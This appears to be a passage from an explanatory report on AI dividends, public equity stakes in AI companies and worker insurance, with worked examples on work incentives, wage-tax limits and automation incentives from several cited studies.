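|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders bill | Owners of large AI companies | Everyone, if Congress chooses cash | None set | Unchanged by equal cash |
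| OpenAI's fund | Undecided | Every citizen | None | Unchanged |
| Trump administration's stakes | AI companies, by agreement | The Treasury, or perhaps households | None set | Unchanged unless payments are tapered |
| Anthropic's accounts | Government, with some company money | Account holders, with priority for exposed jobs | Based on job, not income | Mostly unchanged |
| Amodei's basic income | AI companies or investors | Everyone | None | Unchanged |
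| Byrne's fund | Companies that use public assets | The British public | Depends on the payout rule | Depends on the payout rule |

Anthropic's accounts are the only entry with a built-in condition that could affect people's choices about work. Axios reports that they would give priority to workers whose jobs are exposed to AI. Someone might stay in a threatened occupation to keep that priority, unless the government based it on the job they held on a past date. Payments that depend on losing a job raise larger problems.

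### An owner that also regulates

A government that profits from AI companies may be reluctant to regulate them strictly. When OpenAI discussed giving away the 5% stake, the White House was still deciding when the company could release its most powerful models widely. Some investors told Axios that the offer looked like an attempt to win favour. Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that AI firms may be seeking insurance against regulation and their own struggle to make a profit.

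A national dividend would give voters the same conflict of interest. If a safety rule lowered the value of AI companies by 10%, each person's annual dividend of $1,045 would fall by about $105. Politicians who supported the rule would have to explain the smaller cheque to voters.

The Sanders bill tries to solve this by using the fund's shares for purposes other than profit. A seven-member commission would vote the shares to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and the companies' financial health. Directors chosen by the fund could pursue these goals even at shareholders' expense, without risking a lawsuit. But if the commission blocked a profitable product that was dangerous, it would also cut the public's dividend.

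The president would appoint the commissioners from lists supplied by congressional leaders, and no more than four could belong to the same party. They could not own shares in AI companies or work for one in the five years after leaving. The president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but the Supreme Court has narrowed such protections since 2020.

Canada's national pension fund has stronger safeguards. Its directors are chosen for their professional expertise, and the board, not elected politicians, chooses the managers and investments. Changing its founding law requires broad agreement between the federal government and the provinces. The Hoover Institution argues that these rules reduce political interference but cannot eliminate it. They work partly because the fund's only job is to earn money for pensions. A commission with five goals would find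 it harder to show that a decision was not political.

Public ownership could also distort competition. One critic told Axios that a stake in a single company would signal government approval. The Sanders bill avoids this by taking half of every company above the threshold, and it forbids the commission to coordinate competitors. It also bars the fund from rescuing a failing AI company, though Congress could still do so with other money. Quartz describes the risk that foreign governments might still distrust the companies, as the United States distrusted the Chinese equipment maker Huawei.

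### What a share levy does to investment

David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, called the Sanders proposal a "stupidity tax" and warned against nationalisation (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). How much the levy would discourage investment depends on whether it happens only once, since a surprise levy cannot undo investments already made.

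Sanders's bill would also tax every share a company issues later, although his office calls it a one-time tax. For each new share sold to an investor, the company would have to give another to the Treasury. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion after the first levy, half of it publicly owned, and sells $10 billion of shares to build data centres. If the data centres are worth exactly what they cost, the existing private owners' stake falls from $50 billion to $45 billion, and the public's rises to $55 billion. The existing private owners break even only if the data centres are worth $20 billion, twice their cost.

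Companies could avoid this by investing their profits or borrowing. The public would then bear half the cost and receive half the gain through its shares, so a worthwhile project would stay worthwhile. But many AI laboratories have no profits and would find it hard to borrow enough. More companies would also need to sell shares because an AI business, once split from its parent company as required, could no longer rely on the parent's profits from advertising or retail.

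Shares given to employees count as new shares too. If a company gave an engineer $100,000 of shares, it would owe the Treasury another $100,000 worth, so it would have a reason to pay her in cash. Taxing only the shares that existed on the day the law passed would remove both problems, but the public's stake would then shrink each time a company sold new shares.

The threshold creates a cliff for companies. A start-up worth $10 billion would owe nothing with $199 million of AI revenue but half the company with $201 million. Its owners would gain a great deal by delaying growth or selling the company before it reached the threshold. A levy that started at zero and rose gradually with revenue would be better, for the same reason that a taper is usually better than a benefit cliff.

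Companies might also leave the country. Under the bill, a company that moved its legal home abroad would generally still count as American if its old shareholders kept more than half of the new company. It would also count if its top managers stayed mainly in the United States, along with at least a quarter of its staff, pay, assets or income. These rules would stop moves on paper, but founders could still start new laboratories in Toronto or London, where the United States would struggle to make a company issue shares to its Treasury.

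Lower investment would slow the growth of both the dividend and wages. A smaller levy on existing shares, combined with public purchases at market prices, would raise less money at first but give investors less reason to stay away.

### Cash or control

People who receive cash from the state have no say over the companies that earn it. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, an essay from the research organisation Epoch AI, Trammell and Ho (2026) order proposals by how much control they give citizens. Under a basic income, citizens have only their vote in elections. A public wealth fund adds the votes attached to its shares, which the state casts for them. Universal basic capital gives each person shares of their own. At the end of the range with the most control, Trammell and Ho imagine giving citizens switches that could shut down machines.

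The argument for control starts from the history of democracy. Industry needed workers who could read and lived close together, and both conditions also helped workers to strike and demand the vote. If machines did all the work, people could no longer threaten to withhold their labour, and the machines' owners might stop paying for everyone else. A switch would restore some of that power, though Trammell and Ho accept that doing this badly would bring immense risks.

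They also give a good reason not to give up on cash payments. Rich countries have for decades made large payments to elderly and disabled people whose labour employers do not need. But today's taxpayers expect to grow old themselves, and the owners of an automated economy might feel no such connection to the people they support.

Trammell and Ho give three reasons for the state to hold shares for people instead of paying a cash dividend they could invest themselves: many people would save too little, spreading ownership may protect everyone from a powerful few, and a large fund can make investments that small savers cannot. The last reason favours a fund over individual accounts, because a fund can buy into private companies and vote all its shares together.

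Alaskans could not stop the state from reducing their dividends. Owning shares in the fund would have helped them, because a legislature would find it harder to take shares out of people's own accounts, though it could tax those shares.

Individual accounts could affect work more than a fund. If the government divided the $7 trillion fund equally, each person would own shares worth about $20,900. The fund would pay a worker about $1,045 a year at most, but a worker with her own account could sell her shares to take several months off or retire earlier. Her hourly pay would be the same either way. If Congress let people spend the income but not sell the shares, the accounts would affect work much as a dividend does.

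## Do work incentives still matter if AI does much of the work?

The waste from discouraging work depends on what the work is worth. The warehouse worker's colleague earned $20 an hour, so a 20% taper could waste at most $4 for each hour he gave up. If a robot could do his job for $5 an hour, no employer would pay him more than that, and the same taper could waste at most $1 for each hour he gave up.

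If AI pushes wages down, discouraging work sacrifices less output. But wages can rise while labour's share of income falls. Korinek and Lockwood note that powerful AI would probably raise output greatly, so total earnings could go up or down. Work incentives matter less only for people whose own work is losing value.

### The most a wage tax can raise

Korinek and Lockwood also calculated the most that a flat tax on wages can raise, as a share of output:

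maximum revenue / output = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Capital's share of output is α, so labour's share is 1 − α. The labour supply elasticity, ε, is the percentage change in hours worked when take-home pay per hour changes by 1%.

The formula combines two limits on wage-tax revenue. Revenue can't exceed total wages, which are 1 − α of output, and a higher rate makes people work less, which shrinks output. If the rate is t, hours are proportional to (1 − t)^ε. Output falls proportionally less than hours because labour is only one of its inputs, so it is proportional to (1 − t)^(ε(1 − α)). Revenue is therefore highest at a rate of 1 / (1 + ε(1 − α)), and multiplying that rate by labour's share of output gives the formula.

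The table uses an elasticity of 0.5. The last column shows how much output a 50% wage tax would cost.

| Capital's share | Rate that raises the most | Most revenue, as a share of output | Output lost to a 50% wage tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35%, about today's | 75% | 49% | 20% |
| 55% | 82% | 37% | 14% |
| 90% | 95% | 9.5% | 3% |

In every row, the 50% tax makes people work 29% less. That would reduce output by a fifth today, but by only 3% if capital produced 90% of output. A steep taper would also do less damage in that economy.

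But a wage tax would raise very little by then. A $12,000 dividend for each adult costs about 11% of today's GDP, above the 9.5% maximum, and the government would have other bills to pay. If GDP per person had tripled, the same dividend would cost less than 4% of GDP, but still more than a third of all wages.

The 49% in the first row is not a realistic target today. A 75% tax would reduce output by 37%, so the government would collect about half of a much smaller economy. The formula also assumes a fixed amount of capital, so the maximum would be lower if people saved less because they earned less.

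### Paying people only if they work

Some benefits, such as the earned income credit, go only to people with earnings. In *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, Korinek and Juelfs (2022) examined whether governments should keep this requirement as machines push wages down. They imagined a planner who decides who works, aims for the greatest total well-being, and gives the most work to the most productive people. As machines improve, the people who produce least and enjoy their jobs least stop working first, because the economy loses little when they do. Benefits that require earnings instead encourage low-paid people to keep working.

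Suppose an employer values a woman's work at $4 an hour and she values her free time at $6 an hour. If she gets a dividend whether or not she works, she stays at home. A payment made only if she works might push her into the job, which would waste $2 an hour. If she also values her colleagues' company at $3 an hour, she will take the job even if the dividend doesn't require it.

A work condition therefore helps only if her choice leaves out some benefit of working. Korinek and Juelfs suggest that her work may benefit other people, for example by strengthening social ties or political stability, or benefit her in ways she overlooks, such as giving structure to her day. If either benefit were worth $3 an hour, the job would be worth $7 in all, and she would be wrong to turn it down. Korinek and Juelfs expect that societies could eventually find better ways than paid jobs to provide these benefits.

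Opponents think work is valuable enough to justify building policy around it. Democracy Journal's *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age* proposes a basic income floor for people doing "any type of work or economic contribution", and more jobs that provide purpose and meaning. Representative Greg Casar, writing in The American Prospect, argues that most Americans want to work hard at worthwhile jobs, and wants to tax AI use to fund a jobs programme like Franklin Roosevelt's in the 1930s.

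People's desire to work is a good reason to make sure jobs exist, but a weak reason to withhold money from people without jobs, because those who want a job will look for one anyway. Casar's plan avoids this weakness by creating jobs, but those jobs must still be worth at least as much as the free time they take up. If a public job produces $4 an hour and the worker values the free time at $6 an hour, the job's other benefits must be worth at least $2 an hour.

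Betsey Stevenson, an economist at the University of Michigan, disputes that work gives most Americans meaning. According to the university's Ford School, she notes that people in richer countries report less sense of purpose, and she attributes meaning to people's connections with each other. Countries differ in many other ways, so her comparison is weak evidence about what happens to a person who loses a job. By the third year of the $1,000-a-month trial in Texas and Illinois, recipients were working less, had more money and were no happier than the comparison group. This result is also inconclusive, because cash and free time may add little lasting happiness, or the loss of work may have cancelled out the benefit of the money.

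### When some jobs vanish and most remain

For some years, AI might replace many office workers while electricians and nurses remain in demand. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic's research institute, models the period to 2030 at three speeds of change, without assigning probabilities to the scenarios.

| By 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
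|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
| Effect on jobs | Unemployment up 0.1 points | Employment in office and professional jobs down 4% | Nearly one in five office and professional workers unemployed |

In the extreme scenario, labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%. Because the economy is 32% larger than it would have been without AI, total earnings are almost the same (45% of 132 is 59.4, compared with 60% of 100). But wages in office and professional jobs are 11.5% lower than they would have been, and wages in all other jobs are 34% higher.

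An hour of an electrician's work would then be worth a third more than without AI, so discouraging a laid-off software developer from retraining as an electrician would lose more economic value than it does now. Incentives would matter more in growing occupations and less in shrinking ones. The model assumes no rapid progress in robotics, which could later erode the electrician's advantage.

### Insurance and a dividend together

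Ioana Marinescu, an economist who also studied Alaska's dividend, proposes two programmes in *Resilient by Design* (2025) to cover both the transition to AI and a future with few jobs. AI Adjustment Insurance would give workers who lose their jobs to AI longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance, which covers part of the gap if their new job pays less. The Digital Dividend would pay everyone a small amount of cash, which the government could increase if jobs became scarce across the economy.

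The insurance copies Trade Adjustment Assistance, an American programme for people who lost their jobs to foreign competition. Ioana Marinescu cites a study of the programme's two-year wage insurance in empiricrafting's podcast transcript *Ioana Marinescu on Insuring Workers*. Recipients returned to work sooner, in jobs that paid at least as much as those they would otherwise have found, and the extra payroll tax covered the cost. But Congress capped the budget, so few workers got any help. One of the hosts objected that wage insurance might work less well for millions of people, because they would all be competing for the same jobs. Marinescu agreed that this happens with job-search assistance.

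Suppose an analyst loses a $60,000 job and draws $24,000 a year in unemployment benefits. If she takes a $40,000 job, she loses the benefits, so her participation tax rate is 60% before other taxes. Wage insurance that covers half the gap between her old and new pay for two years would give her $10,000 a year and cut the rate to 35%. This would strengthen her incentive to take the job but weaken her incentive to earn more in it, because each $1,000 raise would reduce the insurance by $500.

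Marinescu is less worried about the unemployment benefits. When applicants far outnumber vacancies, she explains, someone who applies for fewer jobs leaves them open to others, so total employment hardly changes. Her research on the pandemic supports this. The argument is weaker if offices are laying people off while employers of electricians can't find staff, as in the extreme scenario.

The Digital Dividend has no such problem, since people keep it whatever they do. Marinescu would fund it with a small sales tax on digital companies, invest the revenue and pay out the returns. In the empiricrafting interview, the host Andrey Fradkin objected that many people could lose their jobs long before AI had made the country rich enough to support them. If AI added half a percentage point to growth each year, GDP would be only about 2.5% higher after five years, while a $12,000 dividend would cost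 11% of GDP. Marinescu replied that the payment would grow only as the need did, and that it is easier to agree on saving the money now, before people know whether they will win or lose from AI.

### Does paying only displaced workers create a trap?

If insurance for workers displaced by AI stops paying when they find a new job, it creates a benefit cliff. A fixed sum would remove the cliff, but it could still discourage workers from leaving jobs that AI threatens. Suppose a customer service worker expects AI to replace her within a year, and the insurance would be worth $30,000 to her. She would give up that money by moving to a safer job now, so she may wait for the layoff. Employers could also describe ordinary dismissals as AI layoffs to help departing staff.

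Officials would have to decide which layoffs count. Marinescu suggests checking whether the occupation is highly exposed to AI and whether the employer has recently bought AI software, and accepts that some decisions would be wrong. A test based on lost jobs would also exclude young people who were never hired.

### Bores's national trigger

Alex Bores, a New York legislator who was then running for Congress, proposed a different test in April 2026. Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* describes direct payments to Americans that would start if AI displaced large numbers of workers. In *AI Is Moving Fast*, Bores lists three possible national triggers: a sustained fall in the share of people working or looking for work, falling wages in affected industries, or a rapid rise in productivity from AI without matching job growth. The money would also pay for retraining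 and public oversight of AI. His article doesn't specify payment amounts or trigger levels.

A national trigger avoids both traps because no individual can meaningfully affect it. In a country with about 270 million adults, one person who stops looking for work lowers the participation rate by less than a millionth of a percentage point. Nobody would have to prove that AI took their job, and if everyone gets the same payment, people who find work would still receive it. Bores doesn't rule out an income test, which would bring back a taper.

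A payment triggered by falling labor force participation could keep itself going by leading people to work less. In the Texas and Illinois trial, $1,000 a month lowered employment by 3.9 percentage points. If a national payment of that size had a similar effect, and the trigger were a 3-point fall in participation, the payments might continue long after AI had stopped displacing anyone. Participation also falls when the population ages. Requiring wages to fall as well would help, because wages rise when people choose to work less and fall when employers need fewer workers.

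A switch also turns a small change in the statistics into a large change in everyone's income. Marinescu's dividend would avoid this by starting small and growing, and the government would already have a way to pay everyone if a crisis came. Bores's plan would cost less if AI displaced few workers.

| | Who gets paid | What starts or raises the payment | Effect on the reward for work |
|---|---|---|---|
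| AI Adjustment Insurance | People who lose a job to AI | Their own layoff | Benefits end with a new job, and wage insurance shrinks with raises |
| Digital Dividend | Everyone | A decision to expand it as jobs become scarce | None |
| Bores's AI Dividend | Americans, on terms not yet set | National labour market figures | None if the payment is equal |

Bores would raise the money from a tax on AI use, changes to the tax treatment of hiring and AI investment, and warrants in AI companies. A warrant is a right to buy shares at a fixed price. If a share costs $100 today and the warrant lets the government buy it for $500, the warrant pays nothing unless the price rises above $500, and it is worth $300 if the price reaches $800. The warrants would therefore bring in money when AI companies became extremely valuable, which is when Bores expects workers to need it most.

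### Would a dividend slow the layoffs?

In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) built a model in which sharing the profits from AI does not reduce the incentive to replace people, although supporters sometimes hope it would. Workers are also customers, so each firm that replaces staff with AI reduces what people can spend on every firm's products. The firm keeps the whole saving on wages but bears only a small part of the lost sales, so all the firms automate too much and end up with lower profits.

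In one of the paper's numerical examples, scaled to a wage of $100 per task, AI does the task for $30, a saving of $70. Displaced workers recover 30% of their lost pay from new jobs or benefits, and workers spend half their income on the industry's products. Each automated task therefore costs the industry $35 in sales (half of $70). With seven firms, each one loses $5 of that. Automation also gets harder as a firm does more of it, which the model captures with a friction k, here $100:

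share of tasks automated = (saving − firm's share of lost sales) / k = ($70 − $5) / $100 = 65%

If the seven firms could decide together, they would count the full $35 and automate only 35% of tasks. But no firm gains by holding back alone, because it would still lose sales when the others automated. The table shows what different policies would do in this example.

| Policy | Tasks firms automate | Best level for the firms together |
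|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 35% |
| Universal income | 65% | 35% |
| 50% tax on profits | 65% | 35% |
| Benefits that raise recovered pay from 30% to 65% | 67.5% | 52.5% |
| Tax of $30 on each automated task | 35% | 35% |

The universal income doesn't change how much firms automate. Everyone receives the same amount, whether or not they have lost a job, so it raises each firm's sales by a sum that doesn't depend on how many people the firm replaces. The profit tax has no effect either, because it takes the same share of profit at every level of automation. If automating one more task adds $2 to profit, a 50% tax leaves $1, so the firm still automates it.

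Benefits for displaced workers reduce the excess from 30 percentage points to 15 by replacing some of the lost spending, which makes layoffs less harmful. Firms automate slightly more than before, however, and only the tax on automation reduces the number of tasks they hand to AI.

The result for a universal income depends on the payment not changing wages. Korinek and Juelfs expect generous payments to raise wages, because fewer people would compete for jobs. If the wage in the example rose by 5%, replacing a worker would save $75, and firms would automate about 70% of tasks instead of 65%. A dividend could then speed up layoffs, though higher wages would benefit everyone who kept a job.

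The profit tax result depends on firms being able to deduct the full cost of AI, so that the tax falls only on rent, the profit left after those costs. Such a tax would change neither automation nor investment. A tax that also fell on the normal return on data centres would make AI more expensive. If it raised the cost of a task from $30 to $35, firms would automate 60% of tasks.

The model's broader warning depends on the claim that nobody replaces the displaced workers' spending. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas first assume that owners spend none of their profits in the industry. When they relax this assumption, the excess shrinks but doesn't disappear unless owners spend a very large share. The model has no central bank that could cut interest rates to support spending, and it covers a single industry at a single time. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas present the problem as a possible weakness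 in the economy and accept that layoffs may so far be too few for it to show up in data. The scenarios to 2030 leave out the effect of lost spending, so they provide no estimate of its size.

### Tying the payment to capital income

A dividend fixed in dollars would soon matter little in a fast-growing economy. Growiec and colleagues therefore recommend linking a universal income to capital income and funding it with a tax on capital. If capital's share of output rises, the size of the dividend depends heavily on what it is linked to. The table assumes that the dividend starts at $1,000 and that output per person quadruples while capital's share rises from 35% to 70%. It ignores inflation.

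| The dividend rises with | Calculation | Later dividend |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Total wages | $1,000 × 4 × (30 / 65) | About $1,850 |
| Output | $1,000 × 4 | $4,000 |
| Capital income | $1,000 × 4 × (70 / 35) | $8,000 |

A government could fund the last version with a constant tax rate on capital income. With GDP per person at $90,000 and capital's share at 35%, the $1,000 dividend takes about 3.2% of capital income, and the same rate would later provide $8,000. A dividend tied to wages would grow most slowly if AI did much of the work, which is the situation it is meant for.

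The larger payment would have a larger income effect. In the lottery studies, people earned 10 to 50 cents less for each dollar they received, so a worker might earn $800 to $4,000 less because of an $8,000 dividend. If her pay had risen with total wages, from $40,000 to about $74,000, that would be 1% to 5% of it. If everyone responded in the same way and labour produced 30% of output, the loss would be about 0.3% to 1.6% of output.

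The source of the money also matters. Growiec and colleagues predict that a tax on AI use, such as the one Bores proposes, would reduce inequality at first but become less important over time. AI software is easy to copy, so it should become abundant and cheap, while the chips, data centres and robots that run it stay scarce and bring in most of the income. The researchers also discuss a proposal to auction permits to build computing capacity and robots and pay out the revenue as a "Citizen's Dividend". Such an auction would be harder to evade than a tax on profits.

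Giving each person shares would need no formula, because shares grow with the capital they represent. Growiec and colleagues would stop people from selling or accumulating those shares, since ownership would otherwise become concentrated again. They expect capital owners to lobby against linking a universal income to capital income. A government can also drop such a link, as Alaska did when it stopped using its dividend formula. The link would cut the payment when profits fell, so the formula should average capital income over several years.
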